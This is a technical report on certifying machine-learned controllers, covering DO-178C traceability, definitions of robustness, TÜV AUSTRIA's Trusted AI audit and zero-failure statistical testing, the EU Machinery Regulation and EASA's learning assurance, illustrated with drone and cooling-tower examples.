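# Certifying Machine-Learned Control Software with Checklist Audits and Expert Review

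## What is being certified, and what audits and expert reviews each examine

Control software reads sensors and decides what a machine does next, such as how fast a pump runs or how far a rudder turns. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand, and certifiers have checked the rules against a list of requirements. A learned controller does the same job, or advises the person who does it, using a function learned from recorded examples or by trial and error. This function has no written rules for certifiers to read.

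Organisations that must decide whether such a controller is fit for sale or flight therefore ask its developers fixed questions, run tests with numerical pass marks, and have specialists study its design and training. It is an open question how far the specialists' opinions can be trusted, especially on robustness, meaning whether the controller still behaves acceptably when inputs, conditions or components differ from those in training.

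### How a controller is learned

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues write a controller as a function u = κ(r, y, t), where r is the target value, y is what the sensors measure at time t, and u is the action. A neural network can replace κ. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, called weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights.

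Engineers can train a network by imitation, recording what an existing controller or a human operator does in many situations and fitting the network until it gives nearly the same action in each. Researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have done this for a cooling tower, using a network to approximate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. A weakness of imitation is that the recordings include only situations the original controller or operator encountered, and the network's own small errors can lead it into situations that were never recorded.

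The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, usually in simulation, and a formula called the reward scores the result. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) describe a hover controller for the Crazyflie, a 31.5-gram research drone. They trained it on 8,192 simulated copies flying in parallel, in episodes of up to five seconds. The reward subtracts 30 times the squared distance from the hover point and smaller amounts for yaw, speed, rotation and jerky commands. It adds 4 for staying up and subtracts 100 for a crash. To make one version more robust, they also pushed the simulated drone with random forces of up to 0.1 newtons along each axis, about a third of its weight. Varying the simulator's conditions in this way is called domain randomisation.

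People chose the reward, the simulator and the range of disturbances, and the training procedure produced the weights. An examiner who wants to find human reasoning in a learned controller has to look at those choices.

### Why tracing stops at the weights

The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, relies on traceability. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers must link requirements and code in both directions, so that they can justify each line as implementing some requirement. Tracing from requirements to code shows that nothing is missing, while tracing back from code to requirements exposes code that no requirement called for. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard's last revision, adds that tracing should also identify "derived" requirements, which specify behaviour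 beyond what the higher-level requirements contain. A reviewer who found the line "if the height reading is older than 0.1 seconds, hold the last thrust" in a hand-written hover controller could point to the requirement behind it.

Each weight in a trained network takes part in the calculation at every height and tilt. It serves no particular requirement, and changing it alters behaviour a little everywhere. Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing cannot show that the implementation is complete.

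A second conventional check, code coverage, also fails for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software measure which parts of the code their tests run, because code that no test reaches points to a missing test or a superfluous function. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input. A single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage, so the figure reveals neither problem.

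*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites an earlier aviation study that called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Training makes it likely, to a degree that can be measured on data, that the controller meets a requirement, but nobody derives the weights from that requirement. The paper also makes a weaker argument, attributing part of the trouble to non-determinism because testers cannot verify a system by repeating a test if its output varies by design. This seems too strong for a controller whose weights stay frozen in use, since Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of such models as neither random nor unpredictable.

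How much this matters depends on how serious a failure could be. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that learned software can satisfy the few objectives for level D. At higher levels, certifiers need a substitute for tracing. The European regulator's substitute is "learning assurance", which a later section covers. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page still listed ED-324, the industry standard for airborne machine learning, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

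### The certificate and the examinations behind it

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard definition of certification, which is written assurance from an outside party that a product, service or process meets specified requirements. In *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe distinguish this from an audit, which works through a list of checks, while certification guarantees results. They hold that nobody can at present certify machine learning the way conventional software for critical systems is certified, and that auditing is the feasible step. On that view, a certificate for a learned controller may attest only to the results of an audit, so one has to read exactly what it asserts.

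The organisations that issue such statements (certification bodies, in this report) get their authority from different sources. A private body examines a product against a published standard or its own catalogue of requirements, often because the maker wants a certificate to show customers. EU member states designate notified bodies to examine products for which EU law requires an outside assessment, and the same company may work as both a private body and a notified body. Public authorities decide whether to approve aircraft and road vehicles. For cars, this decision is called type approval, and it means the authority has found that the design of a vehicle or component meets the rules and may be sold. Authorities may rely on technical standards written by others. For example, an international committee wrote DO-178C, as Bezzecchi and colleagues recount, and the American and European aviation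 regulators accept it as a means of showing compliance.

These bodies receive evidence in several forms. In a checklist audit, the examiner asks every applicant the same fixed questions and requests documents as proof. A measurement is a test with a numerical result, which the examiner compares with a threshold set beforehand. Expert review is open-ended. Specialists examine the design, data, training and test results, follow up on anything that looks odd, and then give a judgement. Their review goes deepest when they have white-box access, meaning access to the weights, code and training records as well as the outputs. An applicant may also combine all the evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

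These forms overlap more than their definitions suggest. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a group of mostly French aerospace, rail and car engineers, remark that every tool for analysing robustness depends on human decisions. Someone must choose which disturbances to apply, how large to make them and how to measure their size. Even random disturbances come from a range that a person set. A measurement therefore includes expert judgements that were made before the test and aren't visible in the result.

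### Four meanings of robustness

Engineers and researchers use the one word for properties that a controller can have separately.

**Local robustness** concerns one input and its near neighbours. Delseny and colleagues give the formula for a system f at an input x:

for every change r with ‖r‖ < ε, f(x + r) = f(x).

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size considered. The formula suits a classifier, whose output is a label, but a controller outputs a quantity such as thrust, so a tolerance δ replaces strict equality: ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. Mathematicians can prove such a property for some networks, as a later section on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system shows.

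The formula has no term for whether f(x) is correct. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe point out that a model can satisfy it while being consistently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. As an extreme example, a controller that commands the same thrust whatever its sensors read is locally robust at every input, but it would let the drone drift away in a draught.

Practitioners usually take robustness to mean **performance kept up across the operating domain**, according to the same two authors. They expect the figures reached in training to hold in use. arc42, a software-quality site, quotes a stricter ISO definition that requires functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could show. In practice the applicant states an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work, and robustness means good performance throughout it. A controller can perform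 well on average across this domain and still lack local robustness somewhere. It might hold position within 5 centimetres on ten thousand test flights, yet have one tilt angle at which a change of a tenth of a degree makes its thrust command jump. Delseny and colleagues warn that averages over a dataset are not enough to decide whether a system is safe.

In DO-178C, robustness means **correct behaviour under abnormal inputs**, such as a frozen sensor or a reading outside the physically possible range. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* gives a similar definition from a general engineering standard. In this tradition, robustness starts from a written requirement, such as what the software must do when the height sensor freezes. Under the 2012 guide, robustness tests, like all others, must derive from requirements.

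Engineers could draw up a fair list of abnormal inputs for a drone that reads a couple of dozen numbers, but Delseny and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for a drone that steers by camera. Training with noise does not solve this problem either. Saj and colleagues added random millimetre-scale errors to the simulated position, which is a different kind of fault from a reading that sticks at exactly one metre while the drone falls.

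**Stability of the closed loop** is a property of the controller and the machine together, because each action changes the controller's next input. A hovering aircraft is stable if it returns to its resting point after a push and stays there. Fink and colleagues distinguish properties of a single pass through the network from properties of the loop, and most tools for checking networks handle only single-pass properties. To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls at every step until the system reaches its goal. Finding a valid one for a large network remains hard.

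A toy loop shows why a single pass is not enough. Let e be the position error, and let the controller at each step subtract 0.8 times the error it last measured:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.8 · e(t − d),

where d is the age of the measurement in steps. With d = 1 the error swings back and forth and dies out. With d = 2 the swings grow, and an initial error of 1 exceeds 2 by the eighth step. The controller is the same function in both cases and has the same local robustness. Only the delay differs. Stability can also occur without performance, as when a drone settles calmly 40 centimetres below the height it should hold.

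### One hover controller, examined three ways

Suppose a company has used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a hover controller for a 1-kilogram drone. The drone needs about 10 newtons of thrust to hover, and its motors can produce 20 in total. This thrust-to-weight ratio is realistic. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of about two to one for the older Crazyflie. During training, the company varied the drone's mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms and used a reward much like the one above. It wants a certificate that covers payloads of up to 200 grams.

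The auditor checks whether the company kept its test data separate from its training data. The company produces dated logs of 200 test flights, none of which were used in training, so it passes this check. The check is useful because a controller that works in the situations it was trained on may fail in others. But it does not establish which conditions the test flights covered, and all 200 may have taken place indoors without a payload.

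The engineers could also follow the rule and still spoil the test by training thirty controllers and keeping the one that did best on the 200 flights, because the flights would then have been used for selection. Vidot and colleagues describe a third, separate dataset for that kind of tuning. The question fits reinforcement learning badly, because the data come from interaction and there is no fixed dataset to split. In that case, "test data" may mean new runs of the same simulator, with all the simulator's errors still in them.

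The measurement adds 20% to the drone's mass and allows a position error of at most 10 centimetres. If the controller commands 25 newtons more thrust for each metre the drone sags near the hover point, the added payload of 2 newtons makes it sink 2 / 25 = 0.08 metres, or 8 centimetres, so it passes. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) names wrong values for mass, thrust coefficient and battery voltage as causes of steady errors in thrust.

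We learn more about the drone from this result than from the audit, but only under the test conditions, which included a full battery. If a weak battery cut the maximum thrust to 14 newtons, the loaded drone would have only 2 in reserve, because it needs 12 to stay up. A downdraught that took 3 newtons to counter would then saturate the motors, meaning that they would reach their limit, commands for more thrust would have no effect, and the drone would sink. Without the payload, it would have had 4 newtons to spare.

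The tester may also have hung the weight exactly under the centre. Gräfe and colleagues found that errors in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect on the gap between their simulation and real flight.

More measurements help, up to a point. *RoVerFly* (2025) maps a learned controller's errors over a grid of payload masses and cable lengths. But testing five values each for mass, payload position, battery charge, wind and sensor delay would take 3,125 combinations. Simulation makes that many tests practical, but again raises doubt about the simulator's accuracy. The three controllers in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) met their targets for settling time, overshoot and a 2% steady-state error over 100 trials, but all the trials were simulated, and the paper leaves real flight to future work.

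The expert, a control engineer with white-box access, opens the training configuration and checks whether training varied the mass enough and whether the reward leaves out motor saturation. A loaded drone weighs 1.2 kilograms and the training range stopped at 1.1, so the 8-centimetre result came from outside that range. The reward published by Saj and colleagues is an example of one that leaves out saturation. Their simulator caps each rotor's thrust, so the controller can reach the limit during training, but no term in the reward penalises it for doing so. That controller's inputs also exclude the motor signals. The team had to feed them to a separate disturbance estimator, because the higher-level commands do not capture saturation. From the two answers, the expert can predict trouble when a payload, a weak battery and a gust occur together, a combination that neither the audit nor the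 measurement covered.

The expert can still flag a problem that doesn't exist or miss one that does. A controller may cope with saturation even though its reward ignored it, and one that trained on masses up to 1.3 kilograms may still fail at 1.2. The expert may never think of sensor delay. A colleague might also disagree about the mass, since random forces of a third of the drone's weight, such as Saj and colleagues applied, arguably cover the pull of a 20% payload, though not the slower response of a heavier drone. Delseny and colleagues accept that sampling data by professional experience "can be as valid as" random sampling for a specific phenomenon, but they also concede that teams' judgements of data quality are prone to subjectivity.

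Suppose the company widens the mass range, adds a penalty for saturation and retrains the controller, and the expert is then satisfied. The auditor's finding was about the company's records and the measurement was about some flights that took place, but the expert's new judgment is about flights that nobody has made. Can that judgment establish that the controller is robust, in any of the four senses, or can it only support other evidence of robustness?

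## TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate for machine-learning products

TÜV AUSTRIA, a private testing and certification company based near Vienna, offers a certificate called Trusted AI for products that contain machine learning. The certificate relies on fixed questions, measurements and expert review, and its designers have published their reasons for using each. The designers began work in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which draws on several audits of products already in use. Staff of TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners wrote both papers, so both give the designers' view of the scheme.

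### From requirements catalogue to monitoring audit

Suppose a company sells a controller for factory cooling towers. The company trained the controller by imitation, much as the CERN researchers did, on sensor readings paired with the fan speeds that an older controller set. It wants a certificate to show customers.

The company first receives a requirements catalogue, which explains each requirement and its purpose. The auditors use a fuller version, the audit catalogue, which TÜV AUSTRIA keeps private. It adds the proof the auditors need to see and notes on how to check it. The company's developers then do a gap analysis, comparing what they have with the requirements catalogue to find missing documents or tests.

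Before the audit, the auditor and the client agree on its scope and on one of four criticality levels. Level 1 is for products that can't hurt anyone, level 2 for those that could cause limited, non-permanent harm, level 3 for those that could kill someone or disable them for life, and level 4 for those that could do so to many people. Damage to data, services and the environment also counts, and the worst possible effect decides the level. In 2021 the audit catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2. Control software for a factory cooling tower would probably qualify, but the same software would not if the tower cooled a reactor.

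The auditors read the documentation, interview the people responsible for each process and carry out a technical inspection. Winter and colleagues describe this inspection as a check of records such as meeting logs, test reports and measurement results. The auditors then give the company a written report of the positive and negative findings and how they checked each subject. If the audit succeeds, TÜV AUSTRIA issues a certificate for three years. The auditors return for a monitoring audit every year or after a major change. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* page for customers still lists essentially the same steps.

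Winter and colleagues published one part of the private catalogue, and its entry on field tests shows how the types of evidence combine. From level 2 upwards, the applicant must test the product under safe, realistic conditions with entirely new data. Domain experts and auditors set the performance it must reach. The test needs independent supervision only from level 3, so the cooling company could run its own test and give the auditors the documentation.

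TÜV AUSTRIA also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In a November 2025 press release on pressetext, *Reliable AI development starts with TÜV AUSTRIA*, the company advertises gap analyses and preparation for its own certificate. A firm that helps an applicant prepare and then judges the result has a reason to be lenient, unless it keeps the two jobs well separated.

### Three pillars and thirteen sections

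The catalogue has three main parts, which TÜV AUSTRIA calls pillars. Secure Software Development includes developer training, patches and access to data. Ethics and Data Privacy covers discrimination, accessibility and personal data. Functional Requirements, which Schweighofer and colleagues call the core of the scheme, covers the data and the model. It had 12 sections in 2021 and has 13 in the second edition. TÜV AUSTRIA does not label requirements by the kind of examination they need, but the examples below suggest a way to sort them.

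| Functional section | Example of a point to check | What mainly settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case definition | The applicant has named everyone with a role in development | Fixed question |
| 2. Quality characteristics and risk | The thresholds reflect the harm that a wrong output could do | Expert |
| 3. Application domain definition | The stated domain includes every condition that matters in use | Expert |
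| 4. Data collection | Records give the source of each dataset | Fixed question |
| 5. Data analysis | Few records are duplicates | Measurement |
| 6. Data pre-processing | Developers split the data before they scaled it | Fixed question |
| 7. Model development | The task needs a neural network and not a simpler method | Expert |
| 8. Quantitative model inspection | Performance on unseen data exceeds its threshold | Measurement |
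| 9. Qualitative model inspection | The remaining errors have no common cause | Expert |
| 10. Explainability and interpretability | The model does not rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark | Expert |
| 11. Operation | Monitoring detects a change in the inputs | Measurement |
| 12. Failure handling | The system logs every use of its fallback | Fixed question |
| 13. Transparency and communication | The technical documentation has a change history | Fixed question |

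Some requirements need all three. To check whether the test data are independent of the training data, an auditor can ask for the script that split them and count the duplicates, but someone must still think of less obvious links. Winter and colleagues admit that wrong splits are hard to detect in large datasets, and that their auditors therefore checked this point qualitatively. They also remark that checking that a process exists is often more constructive than verifying that it is correct. This makes an audit affordable, but some favourable answers then show only that a procedure exists.

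### Mistakes the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits. Several are forms of data leakage, in which information about the test data or the answers reaches the model during development and makes its results look too good. Some applicants had scaled or filtered a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Others had put images from the same video sequence in both. The cooling company could make the same mistake by shuffling a year of readings and setting aside a fifth of them for testing. For most test readings, the training data would then contain a reading taken a second earlier or later, and a network could do well by memorising it.

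The same paper describes a published medical case that shows why a fixed question can miss this. Researchers trained a pneumonia detector on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data. The model used features specific to those patients, and its performance dropped when the researchers later took the grouping by patient into account. If an auditor had asked whether they had held back validation data, they could truthfully have said yes. Someone had to wonder what the images had in common to find the problem. Once it was known, auditors could add "Did you split by patient?" to a checklist.

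Other applicants had defined the domain badly. One system was meant for all of Europe, but its developers had trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The developers of another had simulated certain operating conditions by applying filters to images, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions. Auditors also found test sets that were too small to support a conclusion, and developers who knew of systematic errors in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score was good.

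The paper gives no counts, and the list can only contain mistakes that somebody noticed. The list is decent evidence that experienced auditors find faults that developers have missed, but it doesn't show what share of the faults they find. The experiments on checklist reviews in a later section come closer to measuring that share.

### Functional trustworthiness

Even an applicant who has made none of these mistakes may have a controller that fails too often. The scheme's central idea, functional trustworthiness, is meant to determine by measurement whether it does. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that nobody can predict analytically what training will produce in a network with millions of weights. The network may work on several inputs and fail on another that lies among them. They conclude that its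 quality can only be measured statistically, by testing it on random samples, as medical researchers do with new drugs. They require three things.

The first is a definition of the application domain precise enough that someone else could draw samples from it. The 2025 version divides this definition into three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the sampling procedure. The cooling company might state that it sells to factories in Central Europe with outdoor temperatures up to 38°C, that the sensors must be accurate to 0.2 degrees, and that a tester should pick a customer's tower and then a day of the year, both at random.

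The sampling procedure affects what an accuracy figure means. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a program that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy requires at least 60% on the red parts. Likewise, a random sample of days will include few heatwaves, but a sample with extra heatwaves won't give the failure rate for an ordinary year unless the tester corrects for them.

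Second, the applicant must derive minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis. For the tower, one might be that the water stays within one degree of its target all day on at least 99% of days.

The third is a statistical test on independent samples. It requires that no information about the samples has reached the training process, not even through an engineer's memory. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because once such a set exists, no one can rule out that some of it has reached training.

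The test must also allow for luck. In an example from the 2025 paper, a classifier has to be more than 90% accurate and gets 94% of its test cases right. With 100 cases, a classifier that was only 90% accurate would have an 11.7% chance of doing at least this well, so the result is not convincing at the usual 5% level. With 200 cases, the chance falls to 3.2%, and the same score is enough.

Certification still depends on expert judgement because the domain is defined in a text, which readers will understand slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law and ask how an "average informed user" would read the definition. This seems reasonable to me as a legal standard but weak as a statistical one.

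The designers have changed their view of how much the test can establish, or at least how they word it. In 2023 Nessler and colleagues wrote that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its developers defined the domain and whether they tested it there. Two years later Schweighofer and colleagues called it an illusion that performance tests alone could determine a system's risks and qualities. In their view, someone must also investigate the design choices, partly to establish that the tests were valid. The expert's main job in this scheme is therefore to confirm that the test results can be trusted.

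### The zero-failure rule

How many samples does such a test need? The smallest convincing test is one without any failures. Let p be the failure rate that the product must stay below, and let α be the accepted risk of passing a product that doesn't. If the true failure rate is p or higher, one random sample passes with a probability of at most 1 − p, and n independent samples all pass with a probability of at most (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this probability to be no larger than α:

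(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, p is 0.01 and α is 0.05. The result is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 samples without a failure. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, which gives the rule of thumb n ≈ 3/p. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free samples. Testing becomes impractical at the rates nuclear protection systems need, as a later section explains.

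The rule can easily reject a good product. A controller that fails on 0.5% of days has half the allowed failure rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 299 days without a failure. The tester can allow one failure by planning for 473 samples, but has to decide this beforehand, because extending the test after a failure gives the product a second chance that the calculation did not include.

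A controller can also pass even if it always fails in certain rare conditions. Suppose the tower's controller fails on every day above 36°C and on no others. If such days make up 0.5% of the year, or about two days, its failure rate is below 1%, but those failures may still matter a great deal to the customer.

### Why controllers are harder to sample

The program that looks for scratches gets its next photograph from the production line regardless of what it decided about the last one. But the fan speed set by the cooling controller changes the water temperature, which is part of the controller's next reading. At one reading per second, the controller would collect 299 readings in just under five minutes, all from the same episode.

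A sample therefore has to be a whole run, such as a day of operation, and the tester has to define failure for the run. Consecutive days on the same tower are not independent. Thirty days without failure in a mild October could provide little more evidence than one. To get 299 independent days, the company would need many towers and dates spread at random over the year, or a much longer test period.

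The tester also can't collect the inputs in advance, because recordings are as limited for testing as they are for imitation training. If the new controller runs the fan 2% too slowly at every reading, the error looks small on the old controller's recordings, but on a real tower the water may warm up all afternoon, well beyond any recorded temperature. The tester can sample the weather, the factory's heat load and the starting state, but then has to run the loop to get the controller's inputs.

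Simulation makes it easy to produce thousands of independent runs. Nessler and colleagues accept partial use of synthetic samples if a precise mathematical argument supports it in the particular case, but they insist that valid testing relies on real-world data. One unsolved problem of certification they list is the gap between a system's training data and the data it receives in use, including the gap between simulation and reality.

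The scheme avoids some of these difficulties by excluding reinforcement learning. TÜV AUSTRIA's page still limits certification to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a desired output, so the hover controller from the previous section would not be eligible. Winter and colleagues defend the exclusion with the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Nobody can say whether each of its moves is correct, because that requires knowing the best possible move. Forbidding "silly" moves would not help either, since a move that looks silly may win the game.

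This argument is stronger for Go than for machines. A tester doesn't need to know the ideal thrust at each moment to see that a drone has crashed, and most buyers would accept slightly worse flying in return for a hard limit on tilt. Once the weights are fixed, a tester can count failed flights the same way for a controller trained by either method. The zero-failure rule could stay as it is, though the catalogue's questions about labels and data splits would need rewriting.

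### Robustness in the scheme

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as keeping a certain level of performance "under deviations from the application domain". In the previous section's terms, the functional test covers performance within the operating domain, and robustness is performance under conditions outside it. For the cooling tower, those conditions could include a day at 41°C.

The applicant needs a way to detect such inputs. An input x is out of distribution if its probability density in the domain is very low, p(x) ≤ ε, but nobody knows p exactly for a real tower. The scheme therefore requires the applicant to describe abnormal scenarios in writing, collect test data for each and measure how often its detector flags them. The auditors also examine what happens after a detection, for example whether the old controller takes over. These tests cover only the listed scenarios,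 so they will not reveal that the applicant overlooked one, such as a delayed sensor.

Deliberate attacks need another kind of test. An attacker searches for a small change δ to the input that makes the error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the right output and L measures the error. Nessler and colleagues point out that random samples from the domain can't measure this risk, because the manipulated inputs usually lie outside it. The scheme has applicants run current attack algorithms against their own model. A failed attack is only modest evidence, since researchers keep breaking defences with attacks designed specifically for them.

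Schweighofer and colleagues make limited use of white-box access. They use explanation methods, which estimate what parts of an input a model relied on, to look for faults rather than to increase trust. They know of no method that can establish that a model uses the right features, though existing methods may show that it uses a wrong one. An expert with these tools can therefore find a reason to reject a controller more easily than a reason to accept it. The paper's discussion of robustness also covers shifting data and uncertainty estimates but not closed-loop stability, which is understandable in a scheme built around predictions.

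### After retraining

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Winter and colleagues state that developers must not change a certified model, and that updates need a new, usually shorter, certification.

The world may change even if the model doesn't. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a bound on the damage. If p is the distribution of inputs at the time of the test, q the distribution later, and d(p, q) the total-variation distance between them, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, then

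|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q).

If 5% of days now bring conditions that never occurred before, the distance is 0.05, and a failure rate of 1% could rise to at most 6%. The bound assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, and the distance is hard to estimate when there are many sensors. Still, the bound gives a reason to monitor inputs when the outputs are hard to check.

If monitoring raises an alarm and the company retrains the model, it can repeat the test, but every repeat is another chance to pass by luck. If thirty versions all had exactly the forbidden failure rate and each were tested separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

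The paper proposes two remedies. In fixed-sequence testing, the company tests each version at the full 5% until one fails, which ends the series. The fallback procedure allows testing to continue after a failure because it divides the 5% among the versions in advance. If the company assigns 2.5% to the first version, 1.5% to the second and 1% to the third, the first needs 368 clean samples to show a failure rate below 1%. If it passes, its share carries over, so the second version is tested at 4% and needs 321 samples. If it fails, its share is lost and the second version needs 418. If the third version fails, none of the 5% is left to test a fourth. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this part of the scheme as ongoing research.

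### What outsiders can check

Schweighofer and colleagues use "certification" to mean a statement that a product meets the requirements in their own catalogue. They acknowledge that the certificate is not part of an accredited scheme, in which a recognised body would have confirmed the certifier's competence, and that it does not replace any assessment required by the EU's AI Act.

Since the full catalogue is private, outsiders can't repeat an audit to check its verdict. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) makes this point about the first version, which the paper could use only as a reference for what to consider.

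They turned to a public alternative, the AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability (which includes robustness), security and data protection. For each, the assessor decides how much protection the application needs, sets criteria, collects evidence that the developers have met them and judges the remaining risk.

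The researchers tried the catalogue on a publicly available AI system. It gave their assessment a clear structure, but they found it cumbersome and slow to use. The system no longer had an active development team, so gaps in the documentation were hard to fill. This was a small trial, and professional auditors might have worked faster. They would still have had trouble with the documentation, because an assessor who asks why developers chose a dataset needs a written record or someone who remembers the decision.

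### Compulsory assessment under the Machinery Regulation

TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate is voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will make outside assessment compulsory for some learned software from 20 January 2027. A notified body will always have to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such systems built in.

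The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches them. In the second, the notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it examines each machine individually. The manufacturer needs this outside assessment even if it follows a published standard, which can be enough for some other machines.

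The rule applies only to software that performs a safety function. It could cover a learned system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, but not an ordinary fan controller. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the term's meaning is debatable. It could mean only software that keeps learning in use, which excludes a controller with frozen weights, or it could more broadly include any behaviour that came from training.

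Under the narrow reading, notified bodies would assess exactly the products that TÜV AUSTRIA won't certify. Nessler and colleagues hold that no statistical test or other functional assessment can establish in advance how a self-optimising system will develop. A notified body could still examine the parts of the product around the learning component. The regulation forbids self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Engineers can often enforce such a limit with a conventional program, which an expert can check line by line, or a mechanical stop, which an expert can measure.

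## Aviation: EASA's learning assurance and staged software reviews

Outside assessment has been routine for aircraft software for decades, and EU law will soon require it for some machines. Aviation authorities review the software during development, using published lists of questions, and their specialists decide how closely to examine it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now extending this practice to learned software, where a reviewer can't trace a requirement to a line of code.

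### How authorities review conventional software

In 1998 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released a "job aid" for software reviews, so that all reviewers would check compliance with DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, in a similar way. The draft *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation* (2004) describes the four reviews. At the planning review, the reviewer checks whether following the developer's plans would satisfy the standard. At the development review, there are enough requirements, design and code to check whether the developers are following those plans. The third review deals with tests and their coverage, and the last with the finished version and any unresolved problems.

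The handbook adds questions in the job aid's format for object-oriented programs, which consist of classes that inherit behaviour from one another. It was never FAA policy, but its questions show how much a fixed question can leave to the reviewer's judgment. One is "Do top-heaviness or deep hierarchies exist (six or more subclasses)?" Anyone can count the subclasses, but if there are six or more, the reviewer must ask how the developers make sure that no class has inherited the wrong behaviour, and then judge whether their method is good enough.

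Another question is how mature a software tool is. The handbook gives one possible sign of immaturity, an unstable configuration, but no minimum age or number of releases. The final review includes the question "Do open problem reports indicate any safety problems or overarching OO [object-oriented] problems?" To answer it, someone has to read each report and work out what the fault could do in flight. A programmer might see a two-second display freeze as a nuisance, but a pilot might think of it happening just before touchdown.

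DO-178C describes reviews as "a qualitative assessment of correctness" that a checklist may guide, in a passage quoted by the software company AdaCore.

Reviewers do not read everything either. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its certification staff, sampling is the primary means of assessing compliance. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and follow it through the software requirements, design and code to the test results. Suppose that 12 of a project's 600 requirements have a broken link somewhere in that chain. A reviewer who follows 30 requirements chosen at random has a 46% chance of finding at least one of them. An experienced reviewer may do better by choosing requirements that look risky, although the order defines sampling as selecting a representative set.

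The authority's specialists also decide how many reviews to hold, if any. The order lists what they should consider, including the software level, the product's complexity, the applicant's experience and any new technology. Its worksheets for this decision are only examples. The FAA has given its staff more discretion over time. Its original 2003 order had a chapter with a section for each stage of review, but its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of that chapter "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews".

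A learned controller would receive close attention under these rules because it is new technology, but a reviewer could trace its requirements only as far as the weights.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's substitute for tracing is learning assurance, which examines the data and the learning process instead of the code. EASA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean defined the term in a joint study, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data outside those samples, according to a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021).

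EASA has worked out the details in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2024), covers software that assists people (Level 1) and software that makes decisions under human oversight (Level 2). It isn't binding, but its numbered objectives show what EASA is likely to expect from applicants. Most objectives come with suggested ways to meet them.

Engineers often draw software development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, because developers verify a learned model once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

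Suppose a company is developing a throttle adviser for a small aeroplane. During landing, a network reads the height, airspeed, headwind, crosswind, aircraft weight and air temperature, and recommends a throttle setting to the pilot. The company trains the network to imitate experienced pilots, using recordings of their flying.

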